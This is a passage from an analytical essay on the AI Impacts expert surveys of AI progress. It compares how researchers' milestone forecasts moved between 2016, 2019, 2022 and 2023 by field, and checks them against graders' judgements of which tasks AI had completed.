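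For example, the LEGO forecast moved earlier with the new method, from 2035 to 2028, but later with the ESPAI method, from 2025 to 2027. Both methods use the same survey answers, and their results differ mostly in the 2016 forecast.

The three distant tasks moved much earlier with either method. These are the forecasts from the ESPAI method, next to those from the 2023 survey:

| Task | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
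|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2032 | 2030 to 2033 |
| Write a bestseller | 2050 | 2035 | About 2030 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2060 | 2042 | 2045 |

For the Putnam and theorems, researchers in 2019 had already given roughly the same dates as respondents in 2023. The early dates in 2022 were therefore not a fluke of that sample, since an independent group had given similar ones three years before. But both comparisons start from the same 2016 answers. If the 2016 sample was unusually pessimistic about these tasks, forecasts would seem to have moved earlier in every later survey.

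The statistical tests are inconclusive. One test showed significant changes for three tasks: the Putnam, the Atari games and sorting images of unfamiliar objects. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results depend on the test. When they combined all 18 tasks, a measure of the total gap between the 2016 and 2019 curves mostly indicated a real change, but a measure of the largest gap at any single date did not.

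### The same people, asked twice

Asking the same people again is the most direct way to find out whether they changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues recontacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey and asked those who took part about the same milestones. They received 84 responses and could match 41 people's milestone forecasts to those people's forecasts from about three years earlier.

With the new method of combining answers, eight of the 18 dates moved earlier among returning respondents, compared with 13 in the fresh sample, so the returning respondents look less optimistic. With the ESPAI method the two groups are almost the same, with six earlier dates among returning respondents and seven in the fresh sample.

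The groups are too small to support much more than that. No task had more than ten returning respondents, and the bestseller task had only one. In 2016, that person gave AI an even chance of writing a bestseller within 50 years, and in 2019 they changed this to 70 years. Another respondent's estimate for AI matching the best Putnam entrants fell from 200 years to five.

Four people estimated both times how long it would be until AI had a 50% chance of being able to write the history essay, and their median rose from 7 years to 25. But the task was harder in the 2019 questionnaire, which described a ten-page college essay instead of a high-school one.

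Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sets of curves across all the tasks (p = 0.68). A separate test compared the 10%, 50% and 90% answers in 58 repeated forecasts on the fixed-probabilities form and found longer timelines in 2019 (p = 0.04). These researchers may have become more cautious, or the stricter wording may explain the difference. The panel does not show a general move towards optimism between 2016 and 2019, but it could easily have missed one.

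In 2022, AI Impacts contacted a second panel, made up of everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey, but its page on the 2022 survey doesn't include that panel's results.

About 45 people answered the same questions in 2016 and 2022. If each gave forecasts for four tasks, they would provide around 180 repeated forecasts, or fewer than six per task. That is too few to track individual tasks such as folding laundry or proving theorems, but all 180 together could show whether the same researchers had changed their predicted dates.

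## Whether forecasts moved most where progress had been seen

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI progress was most visible in language models. If researchers were responding to that progress, they should have shortened their timelines most for tasks that depend on language and left their forecasts for other tasks about the same.

This explanation would be less plausible if forecast timelines had shortened by similar amounts in every field, since that would suggest a general change of mood. It would also be less plausible if forecasts had hardly changed in a field with obvious progress, or if the differences between fields disappeared among tasks that had seemed equally distant in 2022.

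### The tasks by field

Grace and colleagues don't sort the tasks by field, so the grouping below is not theirs. The shifts are averages of the figures in their appendix, which come from people who answered the fixed-probabilities form. The margins are rough because they combine the tasks' 95% ranges as if the tasks were independent.

| Field | Tasks | Average horizon shift (years) | Margin (years either way) |
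|---|---|---|---|
| Language and code | Bestseller, questions with no settled answer, subtitled films, translating text, newly discovered language, Python code, open-ended questions, explaining moves, factoid questions, history essay, telephone banking | 2.7 shorter | 0.9 |
| Speech and music | Speech transcription, Top 40 song, fake song, reading aloud | 2.4 shorter | 1.4 |
| Robotics | 5 km race, laundry, LEGO | 1.3 shorter | 1.9 |
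| Vision | New-angle video, object seen once, sorting images | 1.1 shorter | 1.5 |
| Games | Random new game, Atari after 20 minutes, Go, poker, Angry Birds, all Atari games, StarCraft | 0.8 shorter | 0.9 |
| Mathematics and abstract problems | Putnam, sorting long lists, publishable theorems, physical laws | No change | 2.9 |

Language and code is the only category whose forecast horizons clearly shrank by more than the 1.2 years that passed between the surveys. Horizons for speech and music probably did too, while those for robotics and vision shrank by roughly that amount. Horizons for games and mathematics shrank by less, so their average forecast dates moved later, though by less than the margin of error.

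The contrast is clearer with the fields combined. Horizons shortened by 2.6 years for the 15 language, speech and music tasks and by 0.8 years for the other 17, a difference of 1.8 years with a margin of about 1.2. On this measure, ten of the 32 forecast dates moved later, all in the second group. Ten tasks picked at random from the 32 would all fall in that group about once in 3,300 tries.

That figure overstates the evidence, because anyone who sorts the tasks now can see which ones moved. Some of the placements are also debatable. Explaining a machine's moves could count as a games task, the subtitled films task as speech, and sorting long lists as code. But none of these changes would bring the language average below 2.5 years or raise the games average above 1.0.

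The pattern is similar across all the tasks in the main chart by Grace and colleagues, which also includes people who answered the other form of the question. Of the seven tasks with the largest drops, six involve language or code and the other is the Putnam competition.

A change in who answered is also unlikely to explain the gap. Respondents received tasks at random, so a more optimistic sample in 2023 would have shortened the forecasts in every field.

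### What researchers had seen

Language had the most prominent advances, ChatGPT and GPT-4. But researchers could point to something new in every field:

- **Speech:** OpenAI released Whisper, a system that transcribes speech in many languages, in September 2022.
- **Music:** Google presented MusicLM, which generates music from a written description, in January 2023.
- **Robotics:** Google DeepMind announced RT-2 in July 2023. It uses knowledge learned from web text and images to control a robot arm.
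- **Vision:** In August 2023, researchers presented 3D Gaussian splatting, a fast way to show a photographed scene from new angles.
- **Games:** In January 2023, researchers presented DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without studying human play.
- **Mathematics:** DeepMind published AlphaTensor, which found faster ways to multiply grids of numbers, in October 2022.

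Other fields also advanced, so the hypothesis has to be that progress in language was larger, better known or more relevant to the tasks in the survey. There is some evidence that it was more relevant. Alexander reports that judges found ChatGPT had met five of the 32 milestones. Four of those are language tasks: answering factoid, open-ended and unsettled questions, and explaining a machine's moves. The fifth is sorting long lists. None of the other advances affected so many of the tasks so directly.

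Forecast horizons for those five tasks shortened by an average of 2.3 years, compared with 1.5 years for the other 27. The difference is small because forecasts also moved for language tasks that ChatGPT hadn't completed, such as translating a newly discovered language. Researchers seem to have treated the new models as evidence about language tasks in general.

Angry Birds is one task where little progress had been seen. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that academic labs, which have less computing power than large companies, had won the competition behind this milestone in most years. The competition's organisers suspected that deep learning was poorly suited to the game. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the horizon for Angry Birds shortened by only 0.2 years.

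Grace and colleagues also asked respondents about progress in their own area of AI. In 2022, 56% said it had been faster in the second half of their time in that area than in the first. In 2023, 60% said so, a small rise for such an eventful year. But the typical respondent had worked in the area for five years, so one fast year might not have changed their answer. The published results don't split these answers by field, so they don't show whether language researchers noticed more acceleration than robotics researchers.

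### A general change of mood

On average, forecast dates for the 17 tasks outside language, speech and music moved 0.4 years later, which is within the margin of error. If ChatGPT had made researchers more optimistic about AI as a whole, including areas where it was little evidence of progress, forecasts for robots and games would have moved earlier too.

In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between when researchers expected human-level AI and when they expected individual milestones, such as those involving songs, laundry or theorems. This is another reason to doubt that general optimism drives the task forecasts.

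The HLMI forecast moved earlier by 13 years, even though HLMI includes physical tasks, whose forecasts hardly changed. Researchers may have seen language models as a step towards general intelligence without expecting them to help much with physical tasks such as assembling LEGO. Or the HLMI forecast may have moved further because it was much more distant to begin with.

The same people forecast all four occupations, so their answers can be compared directly. In 2016, AI Impacts found median answers of 10 years for truck driver and 13.5 for retail salesperson, so neither job had seemed much further away than the other. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the horizon for retail salesperson shortened by 3.5 years while the one for truck driver didn't change. Selling involves much more conversation than driving, so this fits the language explanation, although it is only one pair of jobs.

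### Whether distant forecasts simply had further to fall

The main alternative explanation is that longer forecasts had more room to shorten. Forecasts shortened by 3.5 years for the six tasks whose median answer in 2022 was ten years, and by 1.2 years for the 16 tasks whose median answer was five years.

Three of the six ten-year tasks involve language, including writing a bestseller and answering questions with no settled answer, which had the two largest shifts. Forecasts for language tasks might therefore have moved more only because some of those tasks were among the most distant. This can be checked by comparing tasks that had the same, or nearly the same, median answer in 2022. The next table shows their average horizon shifts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, with the number of tasks in brackets.

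| 2022 median answer | Language, speech and music | All other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 1.8 years shorter (3) | No change (3) |
| 5 years | 2.2 years shorter (6) | 0.6 years shorter (10) |
| 6 to 9 years | 2.4 years shorter (3) | No tasks |
| 10 years | 4.5 years shorter (3) | 2.5 years shorter (3) |
| 15 years | No tasks | 0.1 years longer (1) |

In both columns, forecasts shifted more for the ten-year tasks than for the nearest ones, so distance matters. But it doesn't explain the gap between the columns, because at each of the three distances that include both kinds of task, horizons shortened by 1.6 to 2.0 years more for language, speech and music than for the other tasks.

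The five-year row is the best test because it has the most tasks, but it still compares only six tasks with ten, and the gap of 1.6 years has a margin of error of about the same size. The gap also depends partly on the physical laws task, whose horizon grew by 3.5 years. Without it, the average shortening for the other fields rises from 0.6 to 1.0 years, and the gap narrows to 1.2 years.

The evidence for an effect of field is therefore moderate. No single row would be convincing alone, but the gaps are all in the same direction and similar in size. Measuring the effect well would take more tasks, or many more answers for each task. Three robotics tasks and three vision tasks are too few to show whether researchers saw a real difference between those two fields.

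### Cases that fit poorly

ChatGPT seems especially well suited to writing a high-school history essay, and Alexander counts the milestone as reached in 2023. Yet the forecast horizon shortened by only 1.2 years, so the forecast date didn't change.

The short starting horizon explains part of this. The median answer in 2022 was three years, so a fall of 1.2 years shortened the horizon by about two-fifths. The language tasks with five-year horizons shortened by a similar proportion, 2.2 years on average. But the Python task also had a three-year median in 2022, and its horizon shortened by 2.5 years.

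The milestone's description, which requires an essay to "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors", may have affected the forecasts. By October 2023, many teachers were using software meant to detect AI-written text, and some respondents may have thought that an essay had to pass those checks too. Others may have doubted that ChatGPT's essays deserved high grades. Respondents weren't asked for their reasons, so these are only guesses.

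The result for telephone banking is harder to explain. Its horizon also shortened by only 1.2 years, even though the task is mostly conversation and its median answer in 2022 was five years, which left room for a larger fall. Respondents may have been thinking about reliability, since a bank's assistant has to handle unusual requests without annoying customers more than a human operator would. A chatbot that writes fluently but sometimes invents facts might not seem much closer to that standard.

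The forecast time until robots beat the fastest human runners over 5 km fell by 3.5 years, the third-largest fall of any task, although progress in running robots was modest. In 2021, Cassie, a two-legged robot from Oregon State University, took about 53 minutes to run 5 km, roughly four times as long as the fastest humans. In September 2022, the university announced that Cassie had run 100 metres in just under 25 seconds, a record for a two-legged robot but far slower than a top sprinter.

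The forecast for the race may have shifted partly because the milestone was still far off, with a median of ten years in 2022. Forecasts for the other two tasks outside language with ten-year medians, Go and the random new game, also moved closer, by 1.6 and 2.4 years. Chance may explain the rest of the shift, because the margin of error for the race includes an unchanged date. Researchers also didn't become much more optimistic about the other two robotics tasks, laundry and LEGO.

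The horizon for writing a bestseller shortened most, by 6.1 years, although no AI had written one. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that forecasts moved most where there had been progress, if progress means that a system has completed the task. But researchers had just watched AI learn to write fluent prose, so the bestseller is one of the survey's best examples if progress includes getting better at the skills a task needs.

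The second meaning is more sensible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to disprove. Almost any task uses some skill that improved in 2023, so it is easy to explain a change in a forecast after the fact. For example, if the horizon for telephone banking had shortened by four years, ChatGPT would have seemed the obvious reason.

The task about the physical laws of a virtual world had the largest shift in the other direction, with no obvious setback to explain it. It also has a large effect on the average change for mathematics and abstract problems, which was zero. Horizons for the other three tasks in that group shortened by an average of 1.2 years, about the time that passed between the surveys. The group's average is therefore poor evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic about mathematics.

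### The same test for 2016 to 2022

Researchers had six years of progress to react to between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The next table groups the tasks the same way for both periods. Its first column averages the changes in median answers from 2016 to 2022, while the second repeats the averages for 2022 to 2023, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Field | 2016 to 2022 (6 years) | 2022 to 2023 (1.2 years) |
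|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and abstract problems | 17.5 years shorter | No change |
| Language and code | 5.0 years shorter | 2.7 years shorter |
| Speech and music | 4.5 years shorter | 2.4 years shorter |
| Vision | 3.2 years shorter | 1.1 years shorter |
| Robotics | 1.8 years shorter | 1.3 years shorter |
| Games | 0.8 years shorter | 0.8 years shorter |

Between 2016 and 2022, forecasts for language milestones also moved more than those for every other field except mathematics. This appears to support the hypothesis, because language models had already improved a great deal by 2022. Zhang and colleagues point to BERT (Google's 2018 model for interpreting text), GPT-3 (2020) and DeepMind's Gopher (2021).

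But between 2016 and 2022, forecasts for language, speech and music tasks shortened only slightly more than forecasts for other tasks that started with the same median. Fifteen tasks had a ten-year median in 2016. By 2022, the forecasts had shortened by an average of 3.9 years for the nine that involve language, speech or music, and by 3.3 years for the other six. The 0.6-year difference over six years is tiny, especially since most people answered in multiples of five. The difference was larger for tasks with ten-year medians in 2022, reaching 2.0 years after little more than a year.

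A milestone's field therefore seems to have affected how much its forecast changed mostly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That timing fits a response to ChatGPT better than a steady response to research on language models. Researchers could have read about GPT-3 in 2020, but by late 2023 most would have been able to try a much better model themselves.

### Games moved least despite famous results

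Games are the strongest evidence against the hypothesis in the earlier period. Few fields had produced so many famous results. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European StarCraft II server. In July 2019, Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University published Pluribus, which beat top human players at Texas hold 'em poker. In March 2020, DeepMind published Agent57, which beat the standard human benchmark on Atari games.

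Forecast horizons for the seven game tasks shortened by less than a year on average between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The median answer for poker rose from three years to five, even though Pluribus had since beaten professional players.

Some of the game forecasts had little room to fall, since the 2016 medians for poker, Angry Birds and StarCraft were between three and five years. Zhang and colleagues also note that AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players, so it had not completed the StarCraft task. But neither point explains why the poker forecast moved further away. Respondents may not have known about Pluribus, or may have believed that winning the World Series of Poker required more than Pluribus had shown.

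Atari fits the hypothesis better. The median answer for beating professional testers at all the games fell from ten years to five, the largest drop among the game tasks. This change began before DeepMind announced Agent57. Using their own method of combining answers, Zhang and colleagues found that the date for a 50% chance moved from late 2033 in the 2016 survey to 2024 in the 2019 survey. They collected most of the 2019 answers five or six months before the announcement.

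Researchers may have noticed earlier progress on Atari and extrapolated from it. If so, forecasts can change before the best-known result appears, and comparing them only with famous announcements could miss some of the response to progress. Atari alone is not enough to establish this, particularly because the change in its forecast was significant in only one of the two tests Zhang and colleagues used.

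### Why the mathematics forecasts fell so far

The average change for mathematics and abstract problems between the 2016 and 2022 surveys comes almost entirely from two tasks, publishable theorems and the Putnam competition. The median forecast for sorting long lists didn't change, and the median for physical laws fell by only five years, as did the medians for many tasks in other fields.

Observed progress is a weak explanation because both forecast dates were already much earlier in the 2019 survey. BERT existed by then, but it was not a system for solving mathematical problems, and GPT-3 did not exist yet.

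The case that observed progress moved the forecast is stronger for writing a bestseller, which researchers also expected much earlier by 2019. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language processing such as BERT may explain this. But BERT was built mainly to interpret text rather than write it, so it would have been a rather indirect sign that AI would soon produce popular novels.

How distant a task seemed in 2016 predicts the large shifts better than its field does. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, median answers for the four most distant tasks fell by 70% for theorems, 86% for the Putnam, 67% for the bestseller and 50% for the newly discovered language, compared with an average fall of 37% across the 15 tasks with ten-year medians. Forecasts for the two mathematics tasks fell most, but those for the two language tasks also fell by at least half. Distance doesn't explain, however,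 why distant forecasts would shrink by a larger *proportion* than near ones.

Small samples could explain that, since a task can look especially distant by chance in one survey and nearer in the next.

The spread of answers in 2016 and 2019 shows how easily this could happen. All figures below are in years from the survey. A quarter of respondents gave an answer at or below the lower quarter point, and three-quarters gave an answer at or below the upper quarter point.

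| Task | Survey | Lower quarter point | Median | Upper quarter point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove publishable theorems | 2016 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2019 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2016 | 11 | 35 | 65 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2019 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 50 |

The median forecasts fell by 30 years for theorems and 22.5 years for the Putnam, but the upper quartile for theorems didn't change, and the lower quartile for the Putnam fell by only 2.5 years. Both surveys included people who expected AI to do these tasks within a decade or two and others who expected it to take half a century or more. When opinion is this divided, the median can fall by decades because the new sample includes a few more optimists.

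Some researchers may still have changed their minds about mathematics, since respondents in both 2019 and 2022 gave much shorter timelines. But the true change was probably smaller than the medians suggest, and most of it can be explained without progress in AI mathematics.

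## The 2022 forecasts for tasks AI had already done or was about to do

Most forecast dates moved later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. This was a correction if the 2016 dates were too early, but if they were about right, most of the revisions made the forecasts less accurate. By early 2023, enough of the 2016 dates had passed to check how accurate they were.

### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

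Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. A task counts as feasible once a lab could do it within a year, so he subtracted a year and looked at what respondents had expected to be feasible within 5.5 years. He counted a task as done only if someone had shown it publicly, which excludes any undisclosed lab results.

He estimated that respondents had expected AI to do about 9 of the 32 tasks by then. He judged that it had done 10, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The table groups the tasks by their chance of being feasible within 5.5 years, according to the 2016 median answers.

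| Chance within 5.5 years | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

Poker was the task at 90%. Of the seven tasks in the row above it, AI had sorted long lists, sorted images of unfamiliar objects and answered factoid questions, but had not managed StarCraft, Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari task or laundry. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than respondents expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

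He summarised the record with a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Levermore also worked out what respondents would have scored if they had expected every task later or sooner:

| Version of the 2016 forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.26 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
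| Actual forecasts | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

(The top score is 0.26 in his summary but 0.27 in the main text.)

A score of 0.21 is modest. Giving every task a 31% chance would have produced the same score, although no one could have known in advance to choose 31%. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks and got a worse score, 0.31, which suggests that respondents had some idea which tasks would come first. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

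The comparison with later dates is also closer than it looks. Levermore says he rounded chances below 10% up to 10%, but his score for the longest waits can be reproduced only by counting those chances as zero. With the rounding he describes, waits 1.5 times longer score 0.24 and waits 1.5 times shorter score 0.25. It is open to dispute whether AI had learned to sort long lists. If it hadn't, the longer waits would score 0.22, almost the same as the actual forecasts. The 2016 dates were about right on average, but they could have been somewhat too early.

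### Nine tasks that AI had done by 2023

Alexander graded the same list in 2023 and also found no clear bias in the 2016 forecasts, counting six dates as too early and six as too late. He then graded the 2022 forecasts, this time counting nine tasks as done. The dates below come from the median answers.

| Task | Year done, according to Alexander | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
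| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects | 2021 | 2020.5 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python code | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer factoid questions | 2022 | 2021 | 2026.5 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain a machine's moves to a layman | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
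| Write a good history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

AI had already done the first three tasks before the 2022 survey opened, so the right answer for each was zero years. Respondents gave five years for poker and three each for the images and the Python code. All three of Alexander's judges agreed that Pluribus had met the poker milestone in 2019, when it beat professionals including a World Series of Poker champion.

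For eight of the nine tasks, the 2016 forecast was more accurate than the 2022 one. The exception is Python code, the only task whose forecast date moved earlier between the two surveys. The 2016 dates missed by 2.2 years on average and the 2022 dates by 5.7, even though the 2022 respondents had six more years of evidence.

Looking only at finished tasks is unfair to the 2022 respondents because it picks out the cases where a later date was likely to be wrong. AI still couldn't do five other tasks (StarCraft, Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari task, laundry and telephone banking) even though the dates forecast for them in 2016 had passed or were about to. Those dates had to move later, and respondents moved them by four to six years. Even among the finished tasks, the dates for sorting lists and answering factoid questions needed to move about a year later, but respondents moved them by about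 six years.

Still, the forecast dates for the nine tasks that AI had just done or was about to do moved later by a median of five years, compared with two years for the other 23.

Alexander also points out that all nine tasks came earlier than the 2022 forecasts. This is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it sounds, because the earliest date forecast in 2022 was 2024, for Angry Birds, so by 2023 no task could yet have missed its forecast date.

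### The tasks that ChatGPT did

Respondents might have assumed that a survey wouldn't include a solved problem, and so taken the poker question to mean something harder. To test this explanation, Alexander looked at the five tasks that his judges credited to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about four months after the survey closed. No public system had done these tasks when people answered, so the explanation doesn't apply to them.

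The median answers for the five tasks dated 2022 in the table above ranged from 4.5 years for answering factoid questions to 10 years for answering questions with no settled answer. These medians average 6.7 years, compared with 6.0 for the other 27 tasks, so respondents gave no sign of knowing that these five were close.

The forecasts were off by slightly more under the survey's definition of feasible, which allows a year to do the task. If ChatGPT really did all five tasks, OpenAI achieved them within six months of the survey's opening, so they were already feasible when respondents answered. The right answer was then again zero, rather than the few months Alexander uses.

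However, the five misses caused by ChatGPT are closer to one miss than to five, because anyone who failed to foresee it would have got all five tasks wrong. The same applies to Alexander's finding that respondents had given eight of the nine finished tasks less than a 10% chance of being done as early as they were, since five of the nine are the ChatGPT tasks.

The test is also inconclusive for the tasks AI had already done, because two different mistakes could produce similar answers. Respondents may have failed to foresee ChatGPT, but given a date for poker because the question implied that it was unsolved.

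### Whether respondents had the order right

Respondents also did poorly at predicting the order in which AI would do the tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual orders, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. For example, Angry Birds had the shortest forecast of all, but AI still couldn't beat the best players.

When each of the nine finished tasks is paired with each of the 23 unfinished ones, the finished task has the shorter 2022 forecast in 67% of pairs, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%, and the 2016 forecasts for the same tasks give 69%.

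The 2022 respondents were therefore about as good at ordering the tasks as the 2016 respondents, who were not very good at it, and their dates were less accurate. Six more years of evidence don't seem to have helped them tell which tasks AI was close to doing.

### Reading the tasks strictly

Some of the task descriptions, which Grace and colleagues print in full, are demanding enough that a careful reader could deny that AI had done the tasks. The Python task requires a system to write a sorting program when it is "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples. Language models had been trained on many sorting programs, so whether they qualify depends on whether "given" covers training or only the request.

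The list-sorting task has a similar problem. The system must *learn* to sort lists much longer than any in its training set, without being given the form of the solution. A language model trained on many explanations of sorting has already been given that form.

The factoid and open-ended tasks require the system to find its answers on the internet, and those answers must be better than an expert with internet access could give. ChatGPT couldn't search the internet when it was released, so a strict judge could rule that it hadn't done three of the five tasks that Alexander's judges credited to it.

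Reading the task descriptions strictly is a reasonable defence of the 2022 answers, but it makes the 2016 answers look worse. If AI hadn't done the Python, list-sorting, factoid and open-ended tasks, Levermore's count of completed tasks falls from ten to six, while the 2016 forecasts implied about nine. The 2016 dates would then have been too early, and it would have been right to move some of them later.

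It also can't explain why forecasts changed between the two surveys, since both groups read nearly identical task descriptions. And it explains little about the poker forecasts, since the description of that task is one short sentence with no technical conditions.

### Judges who disagree

Shortly after publishing, Levermore changed his mind about two tasks. He had counted StarCraft as done and explaining a machine's moves as not done, and reversing both raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. The whole increase came from the second task, which he had scored as having only a 10% chance, because StarCraft's forecast was 50% and a 50% forecast gets the same score whatever happens.

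The history essay caused the longest argument. Alexander counts it as done in 2023, but Levermore doesn't count it as done by February 2023. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) cited reports of students getting good marks with ChatGPT. Levermore replied that the students had probably done some of the work themselves, and cited a teacher who had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or lower.

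Another commenter had ChatGPT write a 1,200-word essay on the survey's example question, about whaling and the industrial revolution. A friend who teaches history gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass for British pupils aged 14 to 16 but not quite the "high grades" in the task description. Levermore thought GPT-4, released a month after his cut-off, probably met the standard. Counting the essay task as done would raise the 2016 respondents' Brier score to 0.24, because they too had underestimated AI on this task.

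Alexander's grades aren't fully consistent. He counts speech transcription and constructing a video from a new angle as done when he scores the 2016 forecasts, but not when he scores the 2022 forecasts. Counting both as done each time would make the 2022 forecasts look less accurate, because respondents put both tasks in 2027.

Despite these disputes, the two sets of grades agree on eight tasks: poker, image sorting, Python, list sorting, explaining moves and the three kinds of question. Alexander commented on a draft of Levermore's scoring, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent graders. But the main finding doesn't depend on any one grade. For seven of the eight tasks, the 2022 forecast was further from the judged date than the 2016 forecast.

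### Small groups and averages that can't reach zero

Each median in the 2022 survey comes from about 45 people. With so few, chance could easily move a median from three years to five, but is much less likely to move it from zero to five. If seven in ten researchers had believed that AI could already win at poker, the median answer from a random group of 45 would have been above zero less than 1% of the time. Most researchers therefore didn't know about Pluribus, didn't think it counted or didn't want to answer zero. Alexander notes that a few respondents did answer zero.

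The averaging method doesn't affect Alexander's checks, because he used median answers from the fixed-probabilities form, where anyone could write zero. It is a much better excuse for the aggregate forecasts, because fitting the curves and averaging them both make it hard to show that a task has already been done.

On the fixed-years form, the strongest possible answer is a 100% chance within ten years. Any curve that reaches 100% by then fits that answer perfectly, whether its halfway point is next month or several years away. The choice between these curves therefore depends on the fitting software rather than on the respondent's beliefs.

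Combining the curves delays the forecast further. Suppose four in ten respondents are sure a task is already done, and the software records this correctly. The other six in ten give it an even chance of being done within five years, with curves of the same shape as Ana's. The aggregate forecast is then about two years away. It would be zero only if at least half the group were sure the task was done.

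### The same tasks in 2023

Even in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, the aggregate forecasts still put all nine finished tasks in the future.

Most were at least near the start of the 2023 order that Grace and colleagues plot. Simple Python code is first of the 39 tasks and the history essay is second. Angry Birds is still ahead of factoid questions, which are fourth, and poker, which is fifth. Open-ended questions, image sorting and questions with no settled answer are all in the first 12. In the pairing test, the finished task now comes first 79% of the time, up from 67% in 2022. This comparison is rough because the 2023 order comes from aggregate forecasts.

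Respondents expected the other two finished tasks much later. They put list sorting between 2028 and 2030, and explaining a machine's moves between 2030 and 2033, about when they expected AI to assemble any LEGO set. Alexander judged that ChatGPT had done both tasks in 2022. The averaging method can add a couple of years to a forecast when many people think a task is done, but it can't easily add seven or more. Most respondents must have thought these tasks were still unsolved, perhaps because they read the descriptions strictly.

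Some researchers also hadn't caught up on tasks that AI had done before the 2022 survey. On the fixed-probabilities form, the expected wait for image sorting fell by only 0.2 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so its expected date moved about a year later. The wait for poker fell by a year, which left its date almost unchanged. News about language models seems not to have affected these forecasts, perhaps because neither task has much to do with language.

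The forecast for writing Python code is the hardest to excuse, because writing short programs was one of the best-known uses of the new models. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the aggregate forecast as around 2027 in the 2022 survey and 2025 in the 2023 survey. It adds that AI could perhaps already do the task in 2023.

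80,000 Hours takes this as a sign that researchers' estimates have been too pessimistic. That description fits the 2022 forecasts for the finished tasks better than the 2016 forecasts, because the 2016 respondents expected AI to do about as many tasks as it did.

The 2025 date probably also overstates how far away respondents thought the task was. On the fixed-probabilities form, where people could answer zero, the expected wait for Python code fell by 2.5 years, from a 2022 median of three years. The two figures are different summaries of the answers, so subtracting one from the other is only a rough guide, but many of these respondents may have thought that AI could already write the code or would within months.

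## Whether the 2023 forecasts corrected too little or too much

Where the outcome is known, the 2023 forecasts mostly corrected too little. For the nine tasks that Alexander's judges counted as done by then, researchers removed only about a sixth of the error in the 2022 dates. They did not bring the date for publishable theorems forward at all, and three years later a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. No forecast has clearly moved too far yet, but that kind of mistake takes longer to show.

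### Measuring a correction

Call the old forecast date F₁, the new one F₂ and the date the task became feasible A. The share of the error that the revision removed is

share corrected = (F₁ − F₂) / (F₁ − A)

Suppose researchers forecast 2030, then change their forecast to 2028, and AI can do the task in 2024. They needed to move the date by six years and moved it by two, so they corrected one third of the error. The same revision looks very different with other outcomes:

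| Old forecast | New forecast | Outcome | Share corrected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2028 | 2024 | 33% | Too little |
| 2030 | 2028 | 2028 | 100% | Exactly right |
| 2030 | 2028 | 2029 | 200% | Too much |
| 2030 | 2028 | 2032 | −100% | Wrong direction |

A revision from 2030 to 2028 counts as an overcorrection only if AI can first do the task between those two dates. If that happens after 2030, researchers should have moved the date later instead. Most forecast dates moved by less than two years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which leaves little room for overcorrection in this sense.

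It also takes less time to discover that a correction was too small than that it was too large. If AI does a task before the new date, we know at once that the correction was too small. We can tell that it was too large only after the new date has passed without success. As of December 2026, most of the 2023 dates are still in the future, so any tally made now will lean towards undercorrection.

A good forecaster should see about half of all tasks arrive before their forecast dates, so a single early success isn't a forecasting error. Of the 23 tasks that Alexander did not count as done by 2023, a well-calibrated group would have expected about seven to become feasible by December 2026. This estimate assumes that each task has the same chance of being achieved every year, and it uses rough midpoints for the 2023 dates. Two or three early arrivals would therefore prove little by themselves,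 and it matters more how early they were and what they have in common.

When we judge the forecasts, we have to include the tasks AI hasn't yet achieved. If we drop them, only the ones achieved early remain, and the forecasts look too late.

### A related test from economics

Economists have a standard way to check whether forecasters revise too little. In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko compared the errors in economic forecasts with the latest revisions to them. Applied to milestones, their regression is

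A − F₂ = α + β(F₂ − F₁) + noise

The left side is the error that remains after the revision, and F₂ − F₁ is the revision. If forecasters use new information fully, the revision shouldn't predict the remaining error, and β is zero. A positive β means that forecasters tended to correct too little, and a negative β means that they tended to correct too much.

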